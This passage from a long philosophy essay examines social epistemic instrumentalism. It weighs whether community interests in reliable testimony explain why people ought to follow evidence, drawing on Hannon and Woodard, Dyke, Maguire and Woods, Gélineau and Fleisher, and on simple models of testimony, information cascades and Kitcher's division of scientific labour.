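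Suppose that careful parents have raised a member of the imaginary community to feel bad about careless belief, and that this feeling reduces the value of carelessness to the member by 3. Carelessness is then worth 4.95 − 3 = 1.95, the same as with the penalty, even if nobody else finds out. According to Hannon and Woodard, people acquire such feelings through instruction ("You need to provide more evidence for this"), imitation and criticism from others. They say they might feel shame if a journal referee raised an obvious objection they had missed.

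But people feel this shame only if they notice they are being careless. If Alexei convinces himself completely, he may think he has weighed the evidence fairly and feel no shame. The research on bias that Dogramaci cites suggests that this is common. So upbringing can't entirely replace criticism from other people.

The need to teach and enforce the rule also helps to explain why it makes no exception for Alexei's marriage. A rule that let people ignore the evidence when they had more to gain by doing so would be very hard to enforce, because others seldom know how much a person has to gain, and people who are tempted are bad judges of it themselves. It is much easier to teach children not to believe things just because they would like them to be true. Adults who learned this simpler rule will apply it to Alexei without asking about his marriage. Similarly, nobody teaches children to respect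 evidence only on subjects that interest them, which may be why Kelly feels bound by evidence about Russell's left hand.

Williams's point that accuracy fails if people value it only for its usefulness fits this account. Someone who valued it only for that reason would abandon it whenever it stopped being useful. Hearers couldn't tell when that was, so they couldn't safely rely on such a person about anything the person had a stake in. Accuracy is therefore most useful among people who care about it for its own sake. Hannon and Woodard suggest that epistemic obligations may be able to serve their purpose only because people don't think of them as serving one. "Only" may be too strong, because the fear of losing credibility would keep even a calculating person careful some of the time.

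This leaves open why humans can internalise rules that cost them something. Graham favours group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits that help one group outlast another. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober imagine a war between the squibs, who help one another and punish those who don't, and the squabs, who leave everyone to solve their own problems. The squibs will win. Sober and Wilson also sampled twenty-five cultures and found norms of mutual help in all of them. As Graham acknowledges, biologists dismissed group selection for a generation, though it has since regained support. The evidence also concerns helpfulness in general, not careful belief. But social instrumentalists need only the fact that people internalise norms, so they could accept a different account of how the ability evolved.

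### How strongly people condemn unsupported beliefs

People seem to internalise the evidence rule to very different degrees. In *Moralized Rationality*, Ståhl, Zaal and Skitka (2016) developed one questionnaire measuring how far people see reliance on logic and evidence as a moral matter, and another measuring how important it is to them personally. A sample of 579 Americans averaged 3.7 on the moral questionnaire and 5.6 on the personal one. So most participants wanted to be rational themselves but were much less sure that irrationality is a vice.

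The same participants read about a man called John. In some versions he relied on astrology to choose an investment, on an alternative medicine to treat an illness, or on the biblical account of human origins. In others he relied on financial information, regular medicine or the theory of evolution. Participants then rated how much blame he deserved, from 1 to 7. Those with high moral scores (one standard deviation above the average) gave the irrational John 3.97 and the rational one 2.23. Those one standard deviation below the average gave 3.41 and 2.60, a smaller but still significant difference. Both groups also wanted more social distance from the irrational John, and were less willing, for instance, to have him as a neighbour or close friend.

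The blame scale averaged two questions, one about blame and one about praise, with the praise answers reversed. A participant who thought that John deserved neither would therefore score 4, so even the sternest participants may have been withholding praise more than blaming him.

In another study, Ståhl and colleagues told 253 people about a doctor who advised a devout Christian patient to pray. In one version the doctor expected prayer to work as a placebo, and in the other he expected God to answer it. His advice was the same, so any difference in people's reactions must come from his reason for giving it. On a scale from 1 to 7, people with high moral scores rated their wish to punish him at 3.96 if he expected God to help and 2.22 if he expected a placebo effect. For people with low scores the ratings were 2.28 and 2.02, and the difference was not significant.

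Some people react to unsupported beliefs as they would to a moral wrong, and others hardly do. This is compatible with the social account if the second group still trusts careless believers less, and the results for blame and distance suggest that something like this happens. The feeling that the evidence rule is binding may usually be closer to the pub reaction Kauppinen describes than to moral outrage.

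The psychologists Cusimano and Lombrozo found that participants excused some beliefs held against the evidence when there were moral reasons for them. This doesn't obviously help Alexei, whose reasons concern his own happiness, but some people might excuse a mother who believes in her son out of loyalty. If so, ordinary people have internalised a less strict rule than the one philosophers usually state. A community could still enforce this rule, because other people can often recognise a moral reason but can seldom check how much a false belief benefits the person who holds it.

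### Whether explaining the feeling justifies it

Enforcement and upbringing can make almost any rule feel binding. Graham cites Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". He mentions revenge killing and female circumcision as norms that are immoral or stupid, and people who grow up with such norms may feel bound by them. So the feeling that one must follow the evidence doesn't prove that one should. To justify the evidence rule, a social instrumentalist has to appeal to what the rule does for people, which leaves open whether a benefit to the community gives Alexei a reason to comply.

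The explanation also weakens one argument for non-instrumentalism. If their upbringing would make people feel bound by the evidence rule whether or not it had an authority of its own, the feeling is poor evidence that it does. A non-instrumentalist could reply that children also learn arithmetic by being corrected, yet its truth doesn't depend on what teachers insist on, and that parents may teach the evidence rule because they can see that it is right. But it is hard to explain why multiplication tables are so useful without supposing that they are correct, while we can explain why the evidence rule is useful by saying that evidence usually points to the truth, without adding that the rule has any special authority.

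Hannon and Woodard say that epistemic norms are "in force because they are enforced". Laws work in a similar way. A police officer stops a speeding driver because there is a speed limit, and the limit is in force because the police and the courts generally uphold it. Likewise, people criticise Alexei because he broke a norm, and the norm holds because people generally criticise those who break it, so the explanation need not be circular. The slogan implies that if a whole community stopped objecting to wishful thinking, its members would no longer be bound by a norm against it. Hannon and Woodard call epistemic normativity a cultural achievement, so they could accept this and add that the community would do well to bring the norm back.

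If Alexei reads all this, he may still feel uneasy about his belief, just as people who know they learned to find insects disgusting may still be unable to eat one. But he might start to treat the unease as a nuisance. If learning the explanation reduced the penalty of a bad conscience from 3 to 1, a careless member of the imaginary community would get 4.95 − 1 = 3.95, and would again do better than a careful one. A community whose members all accepted the social account might then have less reliable testimony than one that had never heard of it. The account could still be true, but this would be awkward for people who want to publicise it.

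It needn't turn out this way, because people can value something for its own sake while knowing that it is useful. Most people know that friendship is good for their health, and they don't love their friends any less for knowing it. Similarly, someone who cares about the truth could learn why communities encourage this and care just as much afterwards. The explanation is more likely to affect people who follow the evidence because they believe it has an authority independent of human purposes. If Alexei is one of them, he may conclude that he was mistaken about that authority and feel free to believe in Anna. Neither Altay and colleagues nor Ståhl and colleagues tested whether people become less careful when they learn where their standards came from.

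## Whether the group's interest gives each member a reason

Suppose Alexei tells Anna's sister that the marriage is fine, and she later learns that he had already found the letters. She tells him that people can rely on one another only if everyone follows the evidence, and that he relies on other people as much as anyone does. Alexei could agree and still ask why this gives him a reason to believe something that will end his marriage.

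Social instrumentalists disagree about how to answer him. Michelle Dyke argued in 2021 that he does have a reason, because a community's aims give its members reasons for belief. Hannon and Woodard think that he ought to believe what his evidence supports whether or not he has a reason to. *Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (*Philosophy & Social Criticism*, 2025) examines whether social instrumentalism can explain the unconditional authority of epistemic norms. If such authority requires that everyone have a reason to comply, Dyke tries to show that epistemic norms have it, while Hannon and Woodard deny that they do.

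### Reasons that come from a community's aims

Dyke agrees with other instrumentalists that epistemic reasons come from aims, but she traces them to "aims attributable directly to epistemic communities" (quoted in Hannon and Woodard) rather than to the believer's own aims. On her view, people have epistemic reasons because they belong to a group whose aims they would advance by believing well. Kelly's lack of interest in Russell therefore makes no difference. The traveller and the biographer who read the same page have the same reason to believe it if they belong to the same community.

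The view also explains Alexei's case neatly. His wish to stay married gives him a practical reason to believe in Anna, and his community's aims give him an epistemic reason to believe that she is having an affair. Since the two reasons come from different sets of aims, we can judge his belief by the community's aims without considering his marriage. A member who cared nothing for the truth would still have the same epistemic reason as everyone else, so epistemic norms would be very nearly strongly categorical for members of a community.

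Hannon and Woodard are largely sympathetic to this proposal, but they think Willoughby and Matthew Chrisman have found a serious problem with it. It is not clear why belonging to a community with a certain aim should give a person a reason to pursue that aim. If a village wants to win a prize for its flower beds, it doesn't follow that a resident who thinks the competition is silly has a reason to plant geraniums. And if the village wanted to drive out an unpopular family, its aim would give nobody a reason to help.

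In the imaginary community of 100 people, each member's care leaves the community 3 units better off overall but the careful member 1.95 units worse off. If the community could act as a single agent, it would have an excellent reason to want careful members, and it could act on that reason by teaching children to be careful and penalising careless adults. But Dyke needs the further claim that each member has a reason to be careful, and that doesn't follow from these figures.

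A member might have a reason to follow the community's epistemic norms because they share its aim. Willoughby, who rejects Dyke's theory overall, accepts that people often share their community's aim. Willoughby wants to help philosophers as a community understand the world, which requires following epistemic norms in order to communicate with other philosophers and convince them. The same goes for people who want their company or their government to succeed. But a philosopher who stopped wanting to help would lose this reason. It comes from a person's own goals, so it is the kind of reason that individual instrumentalists already recognise. *Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?* reaches a similar conclusion, that instrumentalists can draw on social epistemology without taking a social turn.

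Fairness might also connect the community's aim to Alexei. He depends on his doctor and neighbours to form beliefs carefully, so he seems to take advantage of them if he exempts himself. This looks like a reason for him to follow the evidence. But its force comes from a moral principle about doing one's share, and the community's aim matters only because it determines what his share is. An instrumentalist who relied on fairness would be basing the authority of evidence on morality. Fairness also fits Kelly's example badly, since it is hard to see whom Kelly would treat unfairly by forming no belief about Russell's left hand.

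Membership seems to matter more when people have chosen it. A violinist who would prefer a faster tempo has a reason to follow the conductor, partly because she joined the orchestra and could leave. Nobody chooses to join the community of people who rely on testimony, and leaving it would mean living without anybody else's help. Dyke's defenders could reply that people have reasons to obey the laws of countries they never chose to be born in. But political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether they do, and those who think so usually appeal to something besides the country's aims, such as consent, fairness or the justice of its institutions.

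### Rules that apply to people who don't care about them

Hannon and Woodard hold that epistemic norms are inescapable but not strongly categorical. The norms apply to Alexei whatever he wants, but whether they give him a reason to comply may depend on what he wants. Because Hannon and Woodard don't claim that he inherits reasons from the community, they don't need to explain how its aims could give him any.

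The distinction goes back to a 1972 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Immanuel Kant had held that moral requirements are special because they apply to people regardless of their desires. Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette do this too. Her example is the rule that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person, so "Mrs Smith requests the pleasure of your company" calls for "Mr Jones accepts with pleasure". A guest who thinks this is nonsense and writes back "Sure, see you there" has still broken the rule. Such behaviour "does not cease to offend", Foot wrote, just because the guest is indifferent to the purposes of etiquette. Yet few people would insist that the guest had a reason to write in the third person. Foot concluded that a rule can apply to people regardless of their desires without automatically giving them a reason to follow it,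 and she suspected that the same was true of moral rules.

Hannon and Woodard give the same account of norms about belief. They say a norm applies to someone when other people can appropriately hold that person to account for breaking it. A community that wants reliable testimony has to hold everyone to account, so Alexei can't exempt himself by mentioning his marriage. They also treat this accountability as enough to make it true that he ought to follow his evidence.

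It seems to follow from the meaning of the words that if you ought to do something, you have a reason to do it. Hannon and Woodard have to deny this. They accept that someone who ought to believe what the evidence supports could have no reason at all to do so.

Alexei is probably not such a person, since he is likely to care at least a little what his friends think of his judgement. A clearer example is somebody who is indifferent to truth. Hannon and Woodard compare this person with the philosopher Peter Railton's "anti-epistemologist", who rejects the value of truth and objects to following the evidence. On Dyke's view, the anti-epistemologist still has a reason to follow the evidence, as a member of a community. Hannon and Woodard think the anti-epistemologist may have no reason to follow it, but that other people can still criticise that person.

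Hannon and Woodard's version avoids the doubtful step from a group's aims to a member's reasons. It also doesn't require any strongly categorical norms, which many philosophers doubt exist. But it contradicts Kelly, who judged that he had epistemic *reasons* to believe that Russell was left-handed. Müller and Díaz's participants tended to share his judgement, so it isn't peculiar to philosophers. Hannon and Woodard therefore have to explain why people think there is a reason when there may not be one.

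### Criticising someone who has no reason to comply

The British philosopher Derek Parfit held that if we believe people have no reason to do something, we can't criticise or blame them for not doing it. Hannon and Woodard illustrate the trouble this causes with an uncle who forms his political beliefs entirely from gut feelings. The objection runs as follows:

1. On Hannon and Woodard's view, the uncle may have no reason to follow the evidence, if doing so would serve none of his goals.
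2. If we believe that people have no reason to do something, we can't criticise them for failing to do it.
3. So, if we accept Hannon and Woodard's view, we may have to stop criticising the uncle.
4. But the uncle's indifference to evidence is no excuse, and we can criticise him for it.

Hannon and Woodard reject step 2. They borrow Bernard Williams's example of a man who is so nasty to his wife that no amount of discussion would make him want to treat her better. Williams thought that people have reasons only for what their own motives could lead them to do, so he denied that this man has a reason to be nicer. We can still call him nasty and criticise him for lacking the reasons we wish he had. In the same way, someone who knows that the uncle ignores evidence and believes what he likes knows enough to criticise him, without investigating what he wants.

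The example will persuade only people who share Williams's view of reasons. Others will say that the wife's misery is a reason for her husband to stop, even if he can't appreciate it, just as Mary's pain is a reason for anyone to help her. They will take our criticism of him as evidence that he has this reason. Williams's story also has a victim. If the uncle's opinions hurt nobody, it is less obvious what entitles us to complain about him.

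Hannon and Woodard add that we may be justified in telling the uncle he has a reason even if, strictly speaking, he doesn't. People encourage a nervous student by saying the exam will go well, though they may not believe it. Following Allan Hazlett, Hannon and Woodard suggest that criticism can improve the person who receives it. The uncle may care what his family thinks of him, and their disapproval may make him more careful in future.

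This explains why people would say such things to the uncle, but it doesn't explain why they believe them. Müller and Díaz's participants had nobody to encourage, because they were privately rating statements about a fictional character. And Kelly wasn't trying to improve himself when he judged that he had reasons to believe Russell was left-handed.

Hannon and Woodard's remaining suggestion, which they take from the philosopher Richard Joyce, fits these judgements better. People who accept a system of rules speak from inside it. A chess teacher, for example, tells you that you have a reason to castle without first asking whether you want to win. From inside the system, "you ought to" and "you have a reason to" are two ways of reporting what the rules require. Nearly everyone has learned to speak this way about epistemic rules, so Kelly and the survey participants naturally speak of reasons.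 But it doesn't follow that the person they are talking about really has a reason.

Hannon and Woodard also think that people who hold one another to a standard imply that there is good reason for others to accept it. They can still say that there may be good reason for everyone to accept the rule about evidence, because they will do better in a community that accepts it, but no reason for a particular person to follow it on a particular occasion. An instrumentalist who claimed that a reason to accept a rule always produced a reason to follow it would be open to Smart's complaint about rule worship. Hannon and Woodard avoid the complaint by giving up that claim, but then Alexei can say that the rule is a good one and that he has no reason to follow it tonight.

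### Reasons that hold only within a game

In *The Game of Belief*, Maguire and Woods (2020) give reasons like the chess teacher's a larger role. They start with a player whose best move is to advance a knight, and a passer-by who threatens to punch the player on the nose for making that move. No common scale measures both the strength of a position on the board and the harm of a punch. The player has to ask how important it is to win, and then how much this move would improve the chances of winning. The player should make the move and take the punch in a world championship, but make a different move in a friendly game.

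The example illustrates their view that only practical reasons, which they call authoritative, bear on what people ought to do or believe overall. The fact that a move would win a piece helps determine which move is correct, just as evidence determines which belief is epistemically correct. Practical reasons determine how much it matters to be correct.

Their example of a bomb shows how the two kinds of reason combine. Your evidence strongly suggests that cutting the green wire will blow up a building, and someone offers you fifty dollars not to believe this. You have to choose which wire to cut, so you need an accurate belief about the green one. This need gives you an authoritative reason to believe what the evidence supports, and that reason far outweighs the fifty dollars. Now suppose that you can't affect the wires, and that somebody will blow up the building only if you have the correct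 belief. The evidence and the epistemically correct belief are the same as before, but you now have more reason not to hold that belief.

Maguire and Woods apply this to someone whose evidence shows that a partner is unfaithful. The person has a practical reason to be accurate, and so to believe it, but believing it would be very upsetting, and suspending judgement might be nearly as bad. If the distress outweighs the value of accuracy in both cases, the person ought to believe that the partner is faithful. Alexei's case has the same structure, with the loss of his marriage in place of the distress. Maguire and Woods would say that he has done what he ought to do overall but is still open to epistemic criticism.

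On this view, the community's interest can give Alexei a reason even if he doesn't adopt its aims. Maguire and Woods leave open which considerations count as practical reasons. If the good of other people counts, then the risk of misleading Anna's sister is a reason for him to have accurate beliefs, and he has to weigh it against the marriage. But this reason is only as strong as the risk, so it is very weak if he will never discuss the subject with anyone.

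Maguire and Woods's disagreement with Hannon and Woodard is partly about words. Maguire and Woods would say that the uncle has epistemic reasons which lack authority, while Hannon and Woodard would say that he ought to follow the evidence but may have no reason to. Both pairs hold that he falls short of a standard that other people can hold him to. Maguire and Woods's wording keeps the ordinary link between "ought" and "reason", because the epistemic "ought" goes with epistemic reasons and the overall "ought" with authoritative ones. It also makes Kelly's claim that he has a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed true. This would probably not satisfy Kelly, who thought he had a reason in the same sense that the biographer has a reason to check the spelling of Russell's name.

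Maguire and Woods also help with Parfit's principle. A lecturer who gives a bad essay a high mark under threat of violence may have done the right thing, but the mark is still wrong by academic standards, and the lecturer is open to professional criticism for giving it. So people can fail to meet a standard even when they have sufficient reason to ignore it. Parfit's principle is much more plausible as a claim about blame. Once we learn about the threat, we may still say that the essay deserved a low mark, but it would be unfair to blame the lecturer. Many people would respond similarly to Alexei, judging that he believes badly and feeling sorry for him.

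### What separates evidence from etiquette

Comparing epistemic rules to etiquette and chess may seem to give up what instrumentalists were trying to explain. If the rule about evidence binds the uncle only in the way the rule about invitations binds the rude guest, it seems to have no special authority. Most people would not be much bothered by the guest's reply, but they would object to somebody who ignored overwhelming evidence that a bridge was unsafe.

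Maguire and Woods accept the comparison and challenge their opponents to find a difference between epistemic standards and others. They think evidence matters more than etiquette because people usually have strong practical reasons to have true beliefs. Hannon and Woodard can add that the rule about evidence covers nearly every subject, unlike the rule about invitations, which covers one kind of letter. People can also avoid formal dinners, but they can hardly avoid relying on what other people tell them. Foot suggested that moral rules seem to have a special force because parents and teachers are so strict about them, and the same may be true of the rule about evidence.

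These differences of degree explain why we treat carelessness about a bridge as serious. They do less to explain why the rule seems just as binding when nothing is at stake, as in Kelly's example. If the rule's force came from the importance of the subject, it would have almost none in that case.

Willoughby raises a related problem for instrumentalists who hope to answer Kelly with reasons that hold relative to a standard. Such reasons are far too common. Anybody can declare a standard by which you should now be hopping on one leg. But we usually don't think that people have any reason to meet a standard that is of no use to them. Nobody thinks that a man who doesn't want to play Twister has a reason to put his left foot on a yellow circle. Epistemic and moral reasons seem to be rare exceptions, and saying that they are relative to a standard doesn't explain why.

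Part of the answer is that standards differ in whether anyone holds people to them. Maguire and Woods say that criticism is in order only when a standard is operative, which roughly means in force in the situation. A chess grandmaster's standards are not in force when two beginners play. The hopping standard is in force nowhere, and neither is Worsnip's counter-epistemic standard, which favours false beliefs. Social instrumentalists can explain why communities enforce the epistemic standard but not the counter-epistemic one. People who depend on one another's word need others to believe what the evidence supports, and nobody needs them to believe the opposite. This answers Worsnip better than a comparison with games alone would.

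Willoughby doubts that any explanation of this kind could cover every case. It would have to fit with how people learned their epistemic standards, show why they pay so much attention to them, and apply to every possible believer, including someone on a distant planet who has beliefs but not our surroundings. The social account handles the first two requirements well but the third badly, because on Hannon and Woodard's definition no epistemic norm applies to a castaway if nobody exists to hold her to account. Yet she seems to be believing badly if she decides, on no evidence, that there is fresh water on the next island. Hannon and Woodard can say that we judge her by our own rules, and that she has a practical reason to be careful, since she may die of thirst. Only someone who insists that epistemic norms bind every possible believer needs a further explanation.

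### Who is entitled to complain

You may be right that a stranger ought to brush his teeth without being entitled to reproach him for neglecting them. Philosophers call this entitlement "standing". Dyke (2024), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame*, argues that most instrumentalists can't explain our standing to blame one another for bad beliefs. If Alexei's epistemic reasons come from his own goals, then by ignoring the evidence he has let himself down, much as the stranger has, and it is unclear why he would owe anyone else careful belief.

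Dyke directs this challenge at views that ground the force of epistemic reasons in a person's own ends, so social instrumentalists have room to reply. Anna's sister can complain that she relied on Alexei's word and he misled her. But a stranger who hears the story seems able to criticise him too, even though Alexei has not let the stranger down. Hannon and Woodard answer that people are justified in holding one another to epistemic standards because these standards structure a legitimate practice of accountability. The stranger can object on behalf of that practice, just as someone who isn't in a queue can object to queue-jumping.

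The challenge also assumes that epistemic blame exists. *Scepticism about epistemic blame* claims that there is probably no distinctively epistemic kind of blame. One of its arguments is that evaluating beliefs, for example as irrational, already does everything epistemic blame is supposed to do, so we don't need to suppose that such blame exists too. Piovarchy (2025), in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, replies that the recent arguments against epistemic blame fail. If the sceptics are right, Dyke's problem is smaller, because calling a belief irrational takes less standing than blaming someone for it. Reduced trust, which Kauppinen thinks is the proper response to a breach, may need no standing at all, since nobody has to earn the right to doubt what Alexei tells them about Anna.

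Other philosophers explain the demand for careful belief by what people may expect of one another. In work from 2018, Sanford Goldberg appeals to social practices and social roles to explain which expectations about one another's beliefs are legitimate. For instance, a patient may expect a doctor to know a drug's common side effects, even if the doctor has no interest in pharmacology, and is entitled to complain if the doctor doesn't. Somebody who asks Alexei about his own marriage can also reasonably expect him not to rely on a wish. It is harder to find anyone with a legitimate expectation of Kelly's beliefs about Russell's left hand.

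Buckley (2022), in *Evidence and Epistemic Normativity*, bases the authority of epistemic norms on a practice in which people hold one another accountable by adjusting their trust. He argues that this practice is legitimate, that norms about evidence and knowledge are implicit in it, and that we accept those norms because we take part. He begins with Christine Korsgaard's question about what justifies morality's claims on us. If we learned that politicians had invented moral standards to keep us in line, we could explain our moral practices but would still want to know what justifies those claims. Buckley wants to justify the claims of evidence, and show that we have good reason to accept epistemic norms as legitimate standards for our beliefs.

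Unlike Hannon and Woodard, Buckley rejects instrumentalism, but the two accounts lead to similar conclusions about Alexei. He takes part in the practice every day when he ignores gossips, relies on his doctor, and expects Anna's sister to believe him. If he distrusts other people for their careless beliefs, he is badly placed to object when they distrust him for his. The same is true of the person who is indifferent to truth, unless that person neither trusts nor distrusts anybody. This seems a good reason to accept the practice as fair. Alexei's question to Anna's sister was whether it is also a reason to follow the evidence when doing so would be ruinous. He could grant that she may now trust him less without granting that he should have believed the letters.

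Fleisher, in *Epistemic Practices*, explains epistemic norms as the internal rules of social practices with aims such as truth, knowledge and understanding. People can accept a rule by holding one another to it, even if most of them often break it. The rules of a practice apply to its participants whatever their private aims. A footballer who cares only about his wages can still be offside. In the same way, Alexei and the anti-epistemologist both break a rule of a practice they are taking part in.

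On Fleisher's account, a practice is epistemic only if its rules are reliable enough at producing true belief, knowledge or understanding. It can fail this test if much better rules are available and the people involved are in a position to know it. So a community of astrologers who enforced the rule "believe your horoscope" would not thereby create an epistemic norm. This usefully qualifies the claim that norms are in force because people enforce them, since people can enforce almost any rule. Fleisher also allows different fields to have different rules, because they face different questions with different resources, and thinks that people have to settle on one acceptable set to work together.

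Fleisher's account handles some of the harder examples well. The rules of the practice don't permit anyone to accept the angel's offer and believe that 2+2=5. Kelly's case is easier for Fleisher than for someone who relies on personal expectations, because a practice can have a rule that covers Russell's left hand without anybody having a complaint against Kelly. But Fleisher defines an epistemic reason as one that favours a belief in a way that fits the rules and standards of an epistemic practice. Alexei has such a reason to believe that Anna is having an affair, but he can still ask how much it should weigh against his marriage, just as the footballer can ask whether to let himself be caught offside for a large enough bribe.

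## Whether the group's interest always favours following the evidence

Social instrumentalists trace the authority of epistemic norms to the community's interests because some believers, such as Alexei, do better by ignoring the evidence. But if some communities also do better when their members ignore the evidence, the same puzzle arises for communities. Gélineau argues that a community can benefit in this way even when all it wants is reliable testimony.

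### A false belief that holds a community together

In Gélineau's example, the members of a community share beliefs about the cosmos that they neither formed nor keep by reliable methods. These beliefs give their lives meaning and hold the community together. If the members assessed their cosmology by the evidence, they would give it up, and many would leave, including some of the best informants. Those who stayed would then get worse testimony about everything else.

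Suppose members ask one another equally often about twenty subjects, one of which is cosmology. While they keep their cosmology, they are always wrong about it but right 90 per cent of the time about the other nineteen subjects, an average of 85.5 per cent. If they gave it up, those who stayed might be right 90 per cent of the time about cosmology but only 75 per cent of the time about the rest, an average of just under 76 per cent. A community that cared only about accurate answers would keep the myth.

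Gélineau concludes that social instrumentalists have to say that the members ought to hold the beneficial belief. Most people would judge it unjustified, however much good it does. The same problem arises with the angel who offers other truths in return for believing that 2+2=5. Gélineau's diagnosis is that we judge a belief by the evidence for it rather than by its effects. The diagnosis comes from the philosopher Selim Berker, who objects to theories that assess a belief by how much true belief results from it.

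A social instrumentalist could answer that the myth will do harm in the long run. To protect it, the members have to discourage awkward questions, and people who learn not to ask about the stars may stop asking about medicines. Individual instrumentalists made a similar argument about Alexei's habits, and both arguments work only if people can't confine their carelessness to one subject. But many societies have combined fanciful cosmologies with excellent knowledge of tides, crops and animals.

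Rules with exceptions are hard to enforce, which was a good reason not to make one for Alexei, since his neighbours couldn't tell how much he stood to lose. But that doesn't help much here either, because "don't question the creation story" is as easy to teach as "follow the evidence". Gélineau adds that the members of this community are following the rules it enforces, not making exceptions for themselves.

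Hannon and Woodard could reply that the rule about evidence meets a general human need. They call epistemic norms human inventions, but not arbitrary ones, because the norms help with problems that virtually everyone faces in ordinary circumstances. On this view, an unusual community would get no exemption. But its members could repeat Smart's complaint about rule worship on behalf of the whole community. If the rule has authority only because it helps communities, it is hard to see why it should bind a community that it would break up.

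When Alexei raised this complaint, Hannon and Woodard could reply that the norm applied to him whether or not he had a reason to comply, because the people around him enforced it. They can't give that reply here, because this community enforces belief in the myth. Outsiders can still criticise the members by outside standards, and Hannon and Woodard could accept that what people ought to believe is relative to a community's standards. But Alexei and his friends share a standard, which is why their criticism of him seemed to reflect more than a difference in customs.

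### Communities that enforce bad rules

The cosmology community gains from its bad rule, but a community can also enforce rules that benefit nobody. Gélineau describes a think tank that wants to defend the claim that human activity is not a significant cause of climate change, which its researchers can do only by resisting contrary evidence, however strong. If a group's aims determine what its members ought to believe, these researchers seem obliged to resist that evidence, and hardly anyone would accept that.

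Gélineau considers two replies that social instrumentalists could make. They can say that the think tank's aim isn't epistemic, because achieving it would leave nobody better informed, but then they have to explain what makes an aim epistemic. They can also say that people have a reason to take the means to an aim only if they are permitted to pursue it. Wanting to torture kittens, for example, doesn't give anyone a reason to buy the equipment. Hannon and Woodard have a simpler answer. They hold that the norms that bind people are the ones a community enforces to make testimony reliable, and the think tank enforces its rules for a different purpose.

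Hannon and Woodard have more trouble with people who mean well. Suppose the members of a village believe whatever its oldest resident dreams, and enforce this rule because they sincerely think it makes their testimony reliable. One villager notices that the dreams are usually wrong about the weather and starts watching the clouds instead. Her neighbours stop trusting her. Most people would say she is the only villager who believes as she should. Yet on Hannon and Woodard's view, as Gélineau formulates it, the dream rule binds her, because the villagers enforce it in order to make testimony reliable.

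Dyke's version does better here. As Gélineau sets it out, a community's standards give its members reasons only if following them is the most effective way to achieve the community's epistemic aims, and the dream rule fails that test. Hannon and Woodard judge norms by their usefulness, so they can say that the village has a bad norm and should replace it. But their view implies that the dissenter is breaking the norm that currently binds her, even if she is right to want a different one.

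They could avoid this by adopting Fleisher's requirement of reliability, which would exclude the dream rule as it excluded the astrologers' rule. The dissenter would then break no epistemic norm. But to say that she believes *well*, they need a norm that she follows, and nobody in the village enforces the rule about evidence. If that rule binds the villagers anyway, its force doesn't come from enforcement. If it doesn't, the neighbours who trust the dreams aren't breaking an epistemic norm either.

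### Sharing a rule and having a reliable one

Dogramaci's argument for shared rules doesn't help the villagers, because their rule isn't reliable. But even reliable rules can have a drawback when everyone shares them.

Suppose that three people each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time, and that you go with the majority. If they make their mistakes independently, all three are right 0.7³ = 34.3 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1 per cent of the time, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than any one of them. If you initially thought yes and no equally likely, a unanimous answer should make you about 93 per cent confident if their mistakes are independent, but only 70 per cent confident if they always make the same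 ones.

People can share a rule without sharing their mistakes, as long as they apply it to different evidence. They err together when the rule has a blind spot or when they all rely on the same source. So a community may do better if its members use several reliable rules with different blind spots. But variety doesn't help if the rules are bad. If three independent speakers are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right only 35.2 per cent of the time. *Value of independence between experts* (Wright, 2024) examines what it means for experts to be independent, and argues that some ways of bringing them together in advisory groups are better than others.

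Good reasoning can also lead people to make the same mistake. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes research on information cascades, in which people take turns to draw a few marbles privately from a bag and announce whether they think it holds more red or more blue ones. Each person hears the earlier announcements but doesn't see the earlier draws. Suppose each draw points to the right colour 70 per cent of the time. If the first two people say "red", a third person whose own draw suggests blue should also say "red", since two draws outweigh one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's announcement and should say "red" too, as should everyone after that.

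If people go with their own draw when their evidence is evenly balanced, a long queue will settle on the wrong colour about 16 per cent of the time. The majority of a hundred independent answers would almost certainly be right. Yet everyone in the queue is responding sensibly to their evidence, and most of them do better than if they had relied on their own draw, which would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Zollman reports that in laboratory experiments some people stick to their own draw, and that this can help the people behind them.

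Here, the group seems to benefit when its members ignore some of their evidence. But Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, urge scepticism about the idea that real groups are rational because their members are irrational, and treat cascades as a problem of cooperation instead. This seems right, because the trouble comes from what people announce. If everybody announced their draw as well as their conclusion, they could all believe what the combined evidence supported and the group would lose nothing.

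### Dividing the work of science

Scientists face a similar conflict when they choose what to work on. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, uses the example of the phlogiston theory, an eighteenth-century account of burning that Antoine Lavoisier's chemistry replaced. Kitcher imagines that the evidence slightly favoured phlogiston until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier tipped the balance slightly the other way. If every chemist followed the evidence, they would all change sides as soon as they heard. Anyone organising the research would prefer to keep some chemists on each side, since the two theories were almost equally likely to be true.

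Kitcher develops the point with a model in which a group of chemists wants to find the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If *n* chemists use a method, its chance of success is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose that there are 50 chemists, that *k* is 0.1, and that *p* is 0.5 for the better method and 0.3 for the worse one. If everybody uses the better method, they have a 50 per cent chance of finding the structure. Kitcher's formula for the best number to put on the better method is

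(*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*,

where *N* is the total number of chemists and *p*₁ belongs to the better method. With these figures, it comes to about 28. If the other 22 use the worse method, the group's chance of success rises to 74 per cent.

Chemists who want only a prize would do nearly as well. Kitcher supposes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, so a chemist can improve their chances by leaving a crowded method for a neglected one. In this example, the chemists would stop switching with 33 on the better method and 17 on the worse, which gives the group a 73 per cent chance of success. Chemists driven by vanity and greed would serve the community better than chemists who chose the most promising method for high-minded reasons.

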